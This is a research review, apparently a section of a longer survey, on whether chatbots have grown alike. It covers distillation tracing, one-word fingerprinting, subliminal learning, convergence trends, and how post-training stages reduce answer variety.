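|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Earlier classifier based on grammar | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Comparison with the model from before distillation | 12 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| A language model (Solar Pro 4) as judge | 12 | 12 | 1 | 1 |

SCOUT also traced both of DeepSeek's distilled models to R1, and it didn't mistake either of the original Alibaba models for a student of R1. The other methods' failures on conversation suggest that R1's influence is much harder to detect there. But that influence was still present after other developers retrained the models for their own purposes.

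The twelve successes are weaker evidence than twelve independent ones would be, because all the descendants come from two closely related models and share a teacher. A separate experiment with three other teachers partly makes up for this. Jang and colleagues trained 19 small models on mathematics answers and 19 on conversation, and SCOUT identified the right teacher for 18 of the mathematics models and 15 of the conversation models. When the researchers removed the real teacher from the list of candidates, SCOUT never named a wrong teacher.

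SCOUT can fail when the candidates include models closely related to the teacher, such as the next release in the same series. Further supervised fine-tuning can also hide an earlier teacher. Jang and colleagues therefore warn that a negative result doesn't prove that a developer never used a model's answers, and that a positive result needs support from other evidence.

In their results, later training usually preserved the grammar a student model had copied from its teacher, but repeated optimization did not consistently strengthen it. In thirteen public training histories, the student moved closer to its teacher during distillation, relative to the other candidates, and was still closer than at the start after every later stage. But of the twelve descendants of the R1 students, only seven had a stronger R1 mark than their parent model on one set of mathematics prompts, and only three did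 on the other.

### Fingerprints and family trees

Even one-word answers can reveal where a model comes from. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) gave 165 models ten requests in four languages, such as to pick a random number, name a favourite colour or give the result of a coin flip. Most models answered each request 30 times. When asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max always said 42, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly said 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly said 53.

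Bruckner compared models with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $p$ and $q$ are the distributions of two models' answers, it is

$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for models that never give the same answer. A model that always gives 42 is about 0.31 from one that gives 42 and 47 equally often. For a single request, the median distance was 0.075 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.489 between different models' answers. Models that would all compare time to a river can therefore differ sharply in the numbers they pick.

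Bruckner then assigned every model to the family of its nearest neighbour. The assignments were right 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% expected by chance. Ten of the twelve GLM models from Z.AI, one of the six companies in the US advisory, were nearest to another GLM model. If Z.AI did train on American models' answers, the training evidently didn't erase its models' own character, at least on requests as trivial as these.

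Family resemblance was much weaker across the whole collection. Bruckner sorted all 165 models by similarity into 19 groups, the same as the number of family labels. The groups' agreement with the labels was only 0.023, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One label covered unrelated companies, which made a good match harder. Still, the result is consistent with a population in which close relatives are easy to identify but larger groups are not.

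Bruckner groups models into families by documented descent through weights, so nearest neighbours mostly reveal shared starting models and only sometimes copied answers. The American company Writer markets Palmyra X5 as its own model, but the model's answers were as close to those of an open Qwen model as two samples from one model typically are. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding, not an accusation. The finding adds to the doubt about comparisons between companies, since Kim and colleagues had already found that another Writer model shared almost all its errors with a Google model.

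Training can also make a model less like the one it was built from. Nvidia built one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, but Bruckner found it closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model. Training on Qwen's answers could have caused this, although Bruckner attributes it only to heavy post-training.

A family tree of models based on longer answers seems at first to be evidence against copying. In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave 305 open models 600 questions from standard tests. They turned each answer into an embedding, joined each model's embeddings into one long vector and compressed it. They then built a tree from the distances between the compressed vectors, with a method biologists use for species. The tree roughly matched the order in which model families appeared. On a map of the same data, the Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on answers from its own R1 model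 were close to Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which might suggest that the base model mattered more than the teacher.

However, the largest models in the collection had 70 billion parameters, so R1, which has 671 billion, wasn't on the map, and its students couldn't have appeared next to it. Wu and colleagues also measured meaning, while SCOUT measures grammar. Both results could be right if a student keeps most of its base model's knowledge and picks up its teacher's sentence patterns.

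Neither trees nor similarity scores show who copied whom. As Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, A is as similar to B as B is to A. They infer the direction from probabilities instead. Fine-tuning makes a model assign a higher probability to its training examples, and models built from it inherit the increase. Given the training examples, their method identified a model's true parent 74% of the time, compared with roughly 17% by chance. But it traces descent through weights, not distillation, and it needs probabilities that a text-only chatbot doesn't provide.

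### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model, which is trained on a teacher model's output, can pick up a trait from text that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes their method. They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student trained only on the numbers sometimes named cats as its favourite animal, and made puns about them. The effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and Cloud and colleagues also produced it in a small Qwen model.

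Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models. A short calculation shows why a shared start matters. Suppose that both begin with weights $\theta_0$, and that acquiring the trait moves the teacher to $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is small. On any prompt, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

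$$\delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's weights never move against the direction that gave the teacher its trait, and they move partly along it whenever the two models' outputs differ, even if the prompt is about numbers. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, and the gap between its output and the teacher's does not come from $\Delta$ alone. It can still learn to write similar numbers, but the calculation gives no reason to expect it to pick up the teacher's preference for cats.

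The effect may also depend on how the developer trains the student. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a method that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small set of additional ones. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily check this explanation for the GPT models.

Subliminal learning is therefore unlikely to explain much of the resemblance between chatbots whose developers train their own base models. R1 and its Qwen students started from different weights, so the students presumably learned R1's grammar from the visible text of its answers. Subliminal learning is more plausible between releases that share a base model, or between chatbots from companies that build on the same open model.

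### Copying should produce clusters

SCOUT works only because teachers remain distinguishable, which weakens the view that copying has made all chatbots alike. Suppose two unrelated models give the same answer 20% of the time, and two answers from one model match 50% of the time. A student gives its teacher's kind of answer in a fraction $w$ of cases and its own kind in the rest. It will match its teacher at a rate of $0.2 + 0.3w$, and another student of the same teacher with the same $w$ at a rate of $0.2 + 0.3w^2$.

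| Share copied from the teacher | Student and its teacher | Two students of one teacher | Students of different teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 27.5% | 21.9% | 20% |
| 50% | 35% | 27.5% | 20% |
| 75% | 42.5% | 36.9% | 20% |

Copying makes a student model resemble its own teacher most and that teacher's other students somewhat less. It doesn't change how much students of different teachers resemble each other. When students learn from several teachers, the groups become less distinct, but each student also resembles each of its teachers less. If every student takes half its answers from four unrelated teachers in equal parts, it will match each teacher about 24% of the time and another student about 22% of the time. Copying would make all chatbots much more alike only if most developers copied the same model or the teachers were already alike.

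The teacher models already seem to be alike, since models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI usually compare time to a river. The American accusations are that Chinese companies copied these three, not that the three copied each other. Copying may have spread this comparison to other companies' models, but it doesn't explain why the leading American models share it.

Jiang and colleagues found high similarity scores between OpenAI's or Alibaba's models and other companies' models. This fits copying better, since a model that many others learned from should resemble many of them. But a model with very ordinary answers would also score high with everyone else's, even if no other model had learned from it. Jiang and colleagues' raw scores don't correct for this, as SCOUT's calibration does.

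Copying is also easiest to detect in features that differ a lot between developers, such as phrasing and layout, and Qiu and colleagues found much less similarity in these than in meaning. If distillation were the main cause of the resemblance, one might expect writing style to converge along with ideas, since a student model learns both from the same answers. This is only moderate evidence against copying, because developers could later override a teacher model's layout with their own examples.

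None of these studies estimates how much of the similarity between models comes from copying. An experiment could estimate this by training one base model twice, once on answers that people wrote and once on a teacher model's answers to the same requests, then measuring how similar each version is to the teacher and to chatbots from unrelated developers. If only the second version came closer to the teacher, and neither came closer to the other chatbots, copying would explain clusters of similar models but little of the wider similarity.

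Chatbot text on the web could make models alike without creating such clusters. Base models trained on the same web pages would all learn from the same mixture of chatbots, with the most widely used ones probably contributing most, and would all shift in the same direction. This could affect even the models of companies that never tried to copy a rival.

The evidence for this route is indirect. Fortier and colleagues found that a chatbot-style opening strongly affected the base models they tested, which suggests that those models had seen such text before. When Roe and colleagues trained models on model-written documents, the models' traits seldom grew stronger, so the web may spread existing habits more than it strengthens them. A cleaner test would compare base models trained on web pages from before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, but otherwise trained the same way.

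## Have models grown more alike since 2023?

If developers keep training on one another's outputs, or on a web that is filling up with chatbot text, newer chatbots should resemble each other more than older ones did. They do when measured by embedding similarity, though the increase is slight on everyday requests. But finer measurements of one set of open models show that the content of individual sentences, the vocabulary and the closing remarks have all become less alike since 2024.

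### Three years of open-ended answers

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models that 12 developers released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model listed unusual uses for ten everyday objects, the test Wenger and Kenett had given to people and chatbots. The models also answered the 100 everyday requests Jiang and colleagues had used.

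The researchers grouped the models into nine periods by release date. Within each period, they measured the embedding distance (one minus the similarity) between different developers' answers to the same prompt. They then fitted a straight line through the results.

| Prompts | Distance in the first period | Distance in the last period | Slope per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses for objects | about 0.50 | below 0.40 | −0.0139 |
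| Everyday requests | about 0.34 | just above 0.32 | −0.0017 |

Over the eight steps from the first period to the last, the fitted line for unusual uses falls by about 0.11, roughly a fifth of the starting distance. The line for everyday requests falls by about 0.013, roughly a twenty-fifth. Most of the decline on everyday requests came from 2025 onwards.

To keep developers with many models from dominating, Patel and colleagues repeated the calculation 1,000 times, each time using one randomly chosen model per developer and period. The distance fell in every run, so the trend doesn't depend on which model represents a developer. But the earliest periods, which had the most influence on the trend line, contained few models, so the same ones appeared in many runs.

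Each model gave only one answer per prompt. This is enough to estimate the average similarity between models, but not to find out why it rose. Scale every answer's vector to length 1, and let $m_A$ be the average vector of everything model A might answer to a prompt. The average similarity between two of A's own answers is then $R_A = \lVert m_A \rVert^2$, and the average similarity between an answer from A and one from B is

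$$S_{AB} = m_A \cdot m_B = \sqrt{R_A R_B}\,\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two average vectors. Similarity between models can therefore rise because their typical answers become more alike, which makes $\theta$ smaller, or because each model repeats itself more. If $\cos\theta$ stays at 0.9 while both models' repetition rises from 0.75 to 0.85, the similarity between them rises from 0.675 to 0.765. Someone who consulted both models would get more similar answers, but the models' typical answers would differ in the same way as before.

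Longer answers could also produce some of the trend, because some embedding programs rate longer texts as more similar. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) reports a test on 20,000 comments, cut off at limits from 10 to 150 words. With one embedding program, similarity among the same comments rose from 0.452 to 0.612 as the word limit increased. *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (2023) reports that lengthening the questions "what is NLP?" (natural language processing) and "what is computer vision?" by repeating each one raised their similarity from 0.06 to 0.42. The effect also appeared in a program from the MiniLM series, and Patel and colleagues used a program from that series.

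The researchers did not adjust for length, and the decline on everyday requests is so small that slightly longer answers could account for all of it. The decline on unusual uses is harder to dismiss, but the researchers embedded each model's complete list of uses as a single text. If newer models list a similar number of uses, or explain each one at similar length, some of that similarity would look like agreement on ideas. Patel and colleagues recommend further checks that limit length and measure structure separately.

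### Thirty-two models on benchmark questions

Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, found a similar trend on very different prompts. They gave 32 models from six developers 10,000 questions from 13 public tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, trivia and programming. They then averaged each model's embedding distance to all the other developers' models. Models released later tended to have smaller averages, with a correlation of −0.52.

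The embedding program came from Alibaba, which also made five of the tested models, so Qiao and colleagues repeated the analysis with three programs from other sources. One was 73 times smaller than Alibaba's. The correlations were between −0.52 and −0.55. The trend also held when they compared the individual tokens in each answer instead of one vector for the whole text. The trend is therefore very unlikely to be a quirk of one embedding program.

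However, the calculation compares each model with models from other years as well as its own. Suppose eight developers release one model each: one in 2022, two in 2024 and five in 2026. The distance between any two models equals the number of years between their releases, so models from the same year are identical. The average distance to the other models is 3.4 for the 2022 model, 1.7 for the 2024 models and 1.1 for the 2026 models. The averages fall, although models released together were no more alike in 2026 than in 2024. In the real sample, 22 of the 32 models date from 2025 or 2026, which lowers their average distances in the same way.

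The sample also has no models from 2023. It has one from 2022 and one from 2019, GPT-2, which predates chatbots and was by far the most unusual of the 32. An extreme value at the start of a timeline can strongly affect a correlation, and the published figures include GPT-2.

The biggest complication is probably that most of the 10,000 questions have a right answer, so models that get better at finding it will agree more often. For example, *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) tested OpenAI and Google models on calculating a ratio from transcripts, which a simple counting rule can also do. With newer models, the correlation between the two companies' results rose from 0.37 to 0.61. Both companies' newer models also came closer to the counting rule's results, largely because they were better at judging transcript length.

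Accuracy may not explain all of the similarity, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models also seem to share more of their mistakes. But Qiao and colleagues didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Their result is good evidence that newer models answer test questions more alike, and weak evidence about open-ended requests.

### One-word answers

Length and layout can't affect a one-word answer. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to name one item from each of 95 categories, such as trees or cheeses, and in a separate prompt to pick any word. Most models answered each prompt eight times. For trees, 95% of all answers were "oak".

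Parikh scored each answer by how rare it was among the other models' answers. If a share $p$ of the other models gave the same answer, the score is $-\log_2 p$, with a small adjustment for answers that no other model gave. An answer that half of the others gave scores 1, and one that a quarter gave scores 2. A model with a lower average score gives more conventional answers.

| Series | Average score at selected releases, in order |
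|---|---|
| GPT | 2.06 (GPT-3.5), 1.24 (GPT-6.1 Sol) |
| Gemini | 2.11 (2.5 Pro), 1.13 (3.6 Flash) |
| Grok | 1.82 (4.20), 1.17 (4.5), 1.20 (4.7) |
| Qwen | 1.98 (2.5 72B), 1.20 to 1.57 (version 3 models) |
| DeepSeek | 1.61 (V3-0324), 3.23 (V3.2), 1.81 (V4 Pro) |
| Claude | 2.29 (3 Haiku), 1.00 (Opus 4.5), 1.98 (Sonnet 5.5) |

Four of the six series became more conventional. Claude's score first fell to the lowest of all 105 models, then rose partway back, though not with every release. Across all six series, the correlation between release order and score was −0.27, which would occur by chance about 4% of the time. But that figure mixes small and large models. When Parikh compared models only within each size group, the correlation weakened to −0.12, which could easily occur by chance.

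These scores also depend on how often a model repeats itself. A model that varies its answers will sometimes give a rare one, and across the 105 models, variety and score had a correlation of 0.85. Parikh also tested 25 models that can answer with or without reasoning first, and they averaged 1.54 with reasoning and 2.10 without. Models that reason by default are fairly recent, so some of the decline within a series could come from reasoning rather than from a change in what the model has learned.

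Parikh also compares each model with all the others, whatever their age. But the ranking barely changes when he gives three release eras equal weight, so the large number of recent models has little effect on it.

### What people notice and embeddings miss

Qiu and colleagues questioned whether embedding similarity can settle the matter on its own. They compared answers in 25 ways, covering meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. Besides whole-text embedding similarity, they used a measure of content that works sentence by sentence. If one answer has $m$ sentences with vectors $a_i$ and the other has $n$ sentences with vectors $b_j$, the program finds the best match for every sentence and calculates

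$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j \cos(a_i,b_j), \qquad R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_i \cos(a_i,b_j), \qquad \text{match} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Two answers score high only if most sentences in each have a close counterpart in the other. Sharing a subject is not enough.

To find out which measures match readers' judgements, the researchers had eight people rate 90 pairs of answers on a five-point scale, with three people rating each pair. The raters first judged overall similarity, then judged meaning and form separately a day later. The table shows how strongly five of the measures correlated with those later judgements.

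| Measure | Correlation with judged meaning | Correlation with judged form |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity of whole answers | 0.417 | 0.140 |
| Sentence-by-sentence match | 0.606 | 0.263 |
| Shared phrases | 0.538 | 0.325 |
| Similar length | 0.217 | 0.412 |
| Whether both or neither use lists | 0.161 | 0.590 |

The correlation of 0.140 between embedding similarity and form could be due to chance. But form still affected the raters' overall impressions after Qiu and colleagues controlled for meaning, though less than meaning did.

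One pair of answers explained what a linear graph is in mathematics. Their embedding similarity was 0.852, but raters scored their similarity at an average of 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 for form. One answer was long and divided into sections, and correctly gave each endpoint one connection. The other was short and gave every point two connections, which contradicted its own example.

The results for form are more convincing than those for meaning. Raters agreed much less about meaning, with an agreement score of 0.329 (1 would be perfect) against 0.606 for form, and noisy ratings limit how strongly any measure can correlate with them. The margins of error for the embedding and sentence-by-sentence correlations with meaning also overlap. The researchers left out the pairs with the highest and lowest embedding similarity, which tends to lower the embedding measure's correlation with anything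 else. Embeddings clearly miss layout, but sentence matching may be only a little better than embeddings at capturing meaning.

### How a shared request affects the scale

The 18 models that Qiu and colleagues compared date from 2024 to 2026. Fifteen were fairly small open models, and the others were low-cost models from DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. The scores that put shared meaning far above shared phrasing and layout came from the formula

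$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{intra}}}$$

$D_{\text{intra}}$ is the average distance between two answers from one model to the same request, and $D_{\text{inter}}$ is the average for two different models. $D_{\text{random}}$ is the average for pairs drawn from all requests and models. For embedding similarity and for closing formulas (whether an answer ends with something like "I hope this helps"), the calculations are

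$$N_{\text{embedding}} = \frac{0.895-0.176}{0.895-0.101} \approx 0.905, \qquad N_{\text{closing}} = \frac{0.327-0.304}{0.327-0.100} \approx 0.101$$

By closing formulas, two models' answers to the same request differ nearly as much as randomly chosen answers.

Much of this contrast comes from the random pairs, which usually concern different subjects and so have embeddings that are far apart. Whether an answer ends with an offer of help depends more on the model than on the request, so giving two models the same request does little to make them match. $N$ therefore mainly reflects how far the request, rather than the model, determines the feature.

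A rough calculation suggests that even two people would score well above zero for embedding similarity. $N$ would be about 0.86 for two models and 0.73 for two people, based on the averages from the multilingual study by Davey and colleagues and the typical score that Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers to different prompts. These figures are approximate because the two studies used different prompts, but they show that most of a score of 0.905 could arise without anything peculiar to chatbots.

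### Closer in subject, further apart in wording

To study changes over time, Qiu and colleagues used the 15 open models, which are one release per year from each of five series: Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen, the Allen Institute's Olmo, Z.AI's GLM and IBM's Granite. They compared at least 30 answers per model to each of 279 everyday requests, using the distances directly instead of $N$.

| Measure | Change in distance between models, 2024 to 2026 |
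|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | −10.0% |
| Whether answers use lists | −39.8% |
| Paragraphs per 100 words | −22.3% |
| Sentence-by-sentence content | +9.6% |
| Shared phrases (two measures) | +1.2% and +3.2% |
| Length | +31.5% |
| How common the words are | +32.5% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| Opening formulas | +85.1% |
| Closing formulas | +169.0% |

Of the 25 measures, 21 changed by more than chance would explain. The models moved apart on 14 of those 21, but they converged when measured by embeddings alone.

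The opposite trends in content are compatible because whole answers can grow closer in subject while their sentences come to have less in common. For example, two models might give advice on sleeping better. In 2024, one writes about bedtimes and coffee while the other drifts into general health, but their few sentences on sleep make the same points. In 2026, both keep to sleep and use a list, but one recommends a cooler room and the other less screen time.

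Sentence-level distance may have grown partly because answers came to differ more in length. When one answer is much longer than the other, its extra sentences are less likely to have a close match. The content changes are also modest. Across all 18 models, the distances average 0.176 for whole answers and 0.321 for sentences, so a 10% change is only about 0.02 for whole answers and 0.03 for sentences.

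The large figure for closing formulas could come from a single developer. Five models make ten pairs. Suppose each model ends 5% of its answers with a closing formula, so that in any pair, one model uses a formula and the other doesn't 9.5% of the time. If one model starts using them in half its answers, the four pairs that include it will differ 50% of the time. The average over all ten pairs rises to 25.7%, an increase of about 170%, even though the other four models haven't changed.

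To test for chance, Qiu and colleagues checked whether the changes would hold with a different selection of requests, but not with different models. The releases in each series also differ in size and design. The results show that these 15 models moved apart in wording, but it is much less certain that chatbots in general did. The comparison left out the largest commercial models, which people are more likely to use.

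### Repetition within each model

The clearest trend in this data is that a model's answers to the same request became more alike. Between 2024 and 2026, 22 measures of this similarity changed by more than chance would explain, and 17 of those changes were toward greater similarity. For some features, each model became more consistent while the models grew further apart. For example, the average difference in how common the words were fell from 0.097 to 0.080 within a model and rose from 0.138 to 0.183 between models. Each model seems to have developed a steadier vocabulary of its own.

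At first sight, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, report the opposite. They tested 27 models from OpenAI and the Llama, Gemma and Qwen series, released between late 2022 and 2025, and found that the variety of factual claims had increased in every series except Qwen. For each of 155 topics, they collected answers to 200 differently worded requests, had a language model break the answers into single claims, and grouped claims with the same meaning. If $p_i$ is the share of claims in group $i$, the diversity is

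$$D = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Ten equally common claims give a diversity of 10, but the figure is lower if one claim dominates. To compare models fairly, the researchers reduced each sample until it covered the same estimated share of the claims a model could make.

This is consistent with the rise in repetition, because Qiu and colleagues repeated one request many times while Wright and colleagues varied it. A newer model might write nearly the same essay on a topic every time, yet mention different facts when someone asks for a speech or a summary. It would then repeat itself more than an older model while still covering more of the facts it can produce.

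### The same measures during training

Qiu and colleagues also measured the embedding distance between two open models, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of post-training. It was 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.172 after preference optimization and 0.164 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Preference optimization cut the distance by about a third, far more than the 10% change between the 2024 and 2026 releases. The models' sentences and phrases also became more alike, which had not happened across model generations.

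Many differences in style were already pronounced after supervised fine-tuning. In later stages, the models came to differ more in whether they used headings and stock opening or closing phrases, but less in how many list items they used. The gap in vocabulary variety widened during preference optimization, then narrowed.

The two models have different base models, since Tülu 3 is built on Meta's Llama 3.1, but the Allen Institute post-trained both. Their convergence may therefore reflect one team's data and methods. Models from two competing companies with separate raters might converge less, or not at all.

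### Which results conflict, and what the explanations predict

Patel and colleagues found a modest decline in embedding distance on everyday requests, and so did Qiu and colleagues, who used different models and embedding programs. The finer measures that moved the other way don't contradict this, but they undermine the conclusion that models are converging in everything they write.

The large decline on unusual uses for objects is harder to reconcile with the one-word answers, where Parikh found no reliable overall trend, because both tasks mostly measure ideas rather than style. Models may have converged on what counts as an original idea, which matters for unusual uses but not for one-word answers, where any tree or cheese is acceptable. The decline could also come from the format of the lists, which researchers could test by splitting the lists into single uses and counting how often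 two models suggest the same one.

If repeated optimization keeps pulling models in one direction, each generation should repeat itself more than the last. The 15 open models fit that prediction, but developers could get the same result by optimizing each new model harder, even if no effect carried over from earlier models. The reversals fit less well. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model, yet further training moved the series from fairly conventional one-word answers to some of the most unusual in the census. Under this explanation, models would grow more alike only if developers' rewards favour the same things.

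Shared data could make models converge even if the data never became more alike. Qiao and colleagues prove a bound on how different two models can be. Let $d(A,B)$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of answers, averaged over prompts. Let $T_A$ and $T_B$ be the distributions that their training aims at. Then

$$d(A,B) \le d(T_A,T_B) + e_A + e_B$$

where $e_A$ and $e_B$ depend on how imperfectly each model has learned its target and on how unusual the prompts are compared with its training. If the targets differ by 0.1 and each error term is 0.1, the models can differ by at most 0.3. Halving both errors lowers the limit to 0.2. Better models trained on similar text could therefore become more alike simply by learning it better. But the bound only sets a maximum, and the researchers had no data on the targets or errors of real models, so they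 offer it as a possible account of the trend rather than an explanation.

Shared data and preferences should also affect ideas more than style. The decline in embedding distance between whole answers and the growing differences in vocabulary fit this expectation, but the growing distance between sentences does not. The convergence in the use of lists more likely comes from raters who like lists than from web text, which contains all kinds of layout.

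A model trained on another model's answers should become more like it in phrasing and sentence patterns. On average, the five open series moved apart in phrasing, which counts against such copying as the main cause of any recent convergence among them. But that average covers ten pairs, and one pair could have become closer while the others moved apart. Olmo 3 was trained on Qwen models' answers, so copying should have brought Olmo and Qwen closer together relative to the other nine pairs.

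## Which step of training narrows a model's answers?

Post-training makes a model repeat itself more, but researchers disagree about which step is mainly responsible. A training step should have much the same effect on different data if optimization narrows answers regardless of the data, but it may narrow one model a lot and another only slightly if the data matter more. Most experiments on this question measure how much one model repeats itself, so they give only indirect evidence about how similar models are to each other or how much their writing differs from human writing.

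### Early evidence on preference optimization

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained a small Llama model to summarize Reddit posts. They first trained it on about 120,000 posts with summaries, then used reinforcement learning with a reward model built from about 64,000 human comparisons. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts before and after reinforcement learning. Afterwards, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and in embeddings. A third measure, which checks whether sentences imply or contradict each other, showed no meaningful difference.

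Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. That didn't happen when the researchers used the reward model only to pick the best of 16 summaries from the earlier model, so the reward model alone can't explain the increase in similarity.

The experiment is limited evidence that preference optimization reduces variety, though it is often cited as proof. Early tests on general instructions showed no meaningful difference in variety, possibly because the measures suit short texts. A stronger penalty for departing from the reference model reduced variety further, although in theory it should have preserved it. Kirk and colleagues also started from the supervised model rather than the base model, so they couldn't tell how much variety supervised fine-tuning had already removed.

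West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the base model of Llama 3.1 with Meta's post-trained version and with three stages of Tülu 3. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the post-trained models strongly favoured 7. The base model also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin. People favour 7 too, so a model that overuses it isn't necessarily further from human answers than one that picks evenly.

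The models also played two games in which a predictable player loses. Their opponent was a program that had access to the probability of each move and countered the most likely one. The table shows wins minus losses, in percentage points, for the model with 70 billion parameters.

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Completely unpredictable player | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
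| After supervised fine-tuning | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| After preference optimization | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | −33.6 | −33.6 |

Which training step narrows a model's answers more depends on the task, even when the base model and training data are the same. Preference optimization narrowed them more than supervised fine-tuning did in rock-paper-scissors, but less in hide-and-seek.

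In a poetry contest, the base model won for originality on all four topics but never for pleasantness. Across the poems, readers' preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). Raters who share these readers' tastes could therefore steer models away from unusual writing, although the contest used only five poems per model on each topic.

### The same steps with different data

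Karouzos and colleagues varied the data as well as the training step. They tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, usually with 500 prompts per task and 16 answers per prompt. Their main measure of variety was the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt, which is one minus within-model repetition.

Three of the versions come from the line that reasons before answering, and three from the line that answers directly. Both lines went through supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in that order. Six other versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

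The reasoning line had two main teachers. According to Ettinger and colleagues, Alibaba's QwQ-32B wrote about 78% of the example answers, including most of the mathematics, and DeepSeek's R1 wrote about 12%, including the answers to everyday conversation. Many mathematics and coding problems appeared up to 16 times with different answers, but the answers to a given problem usually came from the same teacher.

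The direct line learned from about 2.2 million examples, which came from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The mix of subjects was also different. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused this recipe, lists 302,406 examples based on WildChat requests in the direct data and 83,054 in the reasoning data. The comparison therefore changes both the sources of the answers and the subjects of the requests.

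The next table shows how much of the base model's variety each step removed or restored, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Training line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, two main teachers | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Direct, many sources | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7% | 93% |

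The same steps had different effects in the two lines, which supports the view that data matter. But the direct line started from the reasoning model after supervised fine-tuning, not from the base model. That first round of fine-tuning had left only 38% of the original variety, and fine-tuning on the new, broader data raised it to 62%. Nobody trained the base model on the broader data alone, so the drop to 38% doesn't show what that data would have done by itself.

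Karouzos and colleagues think preference optimization removed more variety from the direct line mainly because that line had more left. This can't be the whole reason, because the direct line also lost a larger share of what remained, about 37% compared with about 11% for the reasoning line. The two lines also used different preference data. The direct line's data included longer conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model, and the Olmo team had adjusted it to encourage short answers.

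Both lines ended with about a third of the original variety, so the researchers suggest that data affect when a model loses variety more than how much it keeps in the end. Two lines are too few to establish this, especially since one was developed from the other.

### Open-ended requests tell a different story

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. The table shows the percentage of base variety lost at the first two steps.

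| Task | Reasoning line: supervised / preference | Direct line: supervised / preference |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 56 / 7 | 47 / 15 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 56 / 6 | 49 / 9 |
| Contested topics (PRISM) | 75 / 3 | 65 / 11 |
| Varied user requests (WildBench) | 52 / 2 | 61 / 2 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 80 / 6 | 37 / 44 |
| Predicting what code does (CRUXEval) | 60 / 8 | 9 / 63 |

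On the first four tasks, which are closest to ordinary chatbot use, both lines lost most of their variety during supervised fine-tuning. The broader data restored little of it, and on WildBench it reduced the remaining variety from 48% to 39%. The averages differ largely because of the results on summaries, mathematics and reasoning about code.

Karouzos and colleagues recommend using more teachers to preserve variety. Their results support this for some tasks, but only weakly for the kind of request that chatbots from different companies seem to answer so similarly. The additional teachers may already have given similar answers to those requests.

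The researchers also tested whether writing out its reasoning makes a model less varied. They reported that variety didn't recover when the reasoning models answered directly. On most tasks, removing the reasoning changed little, which suggests that the narrowing comes from what the model has learned. The detailed results show an exception for summaries of Reddit posts, where variety rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. But the summaries also got worse. Their win rate against reference summaries fell from 38.2% to 12.5%, so some of the added variety probably came from poor summaries.

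### Wrong answers and good alternatives

Some loss of variety is an improvement, as when a model that used to give six different answers to a sum now always gives the right one. But users may lose something worth having when a model that used to write six kinds of story now writes only one.

To separate the two, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among all answers and then among correct ones only. Let $A$ be the average distance between all answers and $C$ the average between correct answers. The share of the loss that remains after leaving out mistakes is

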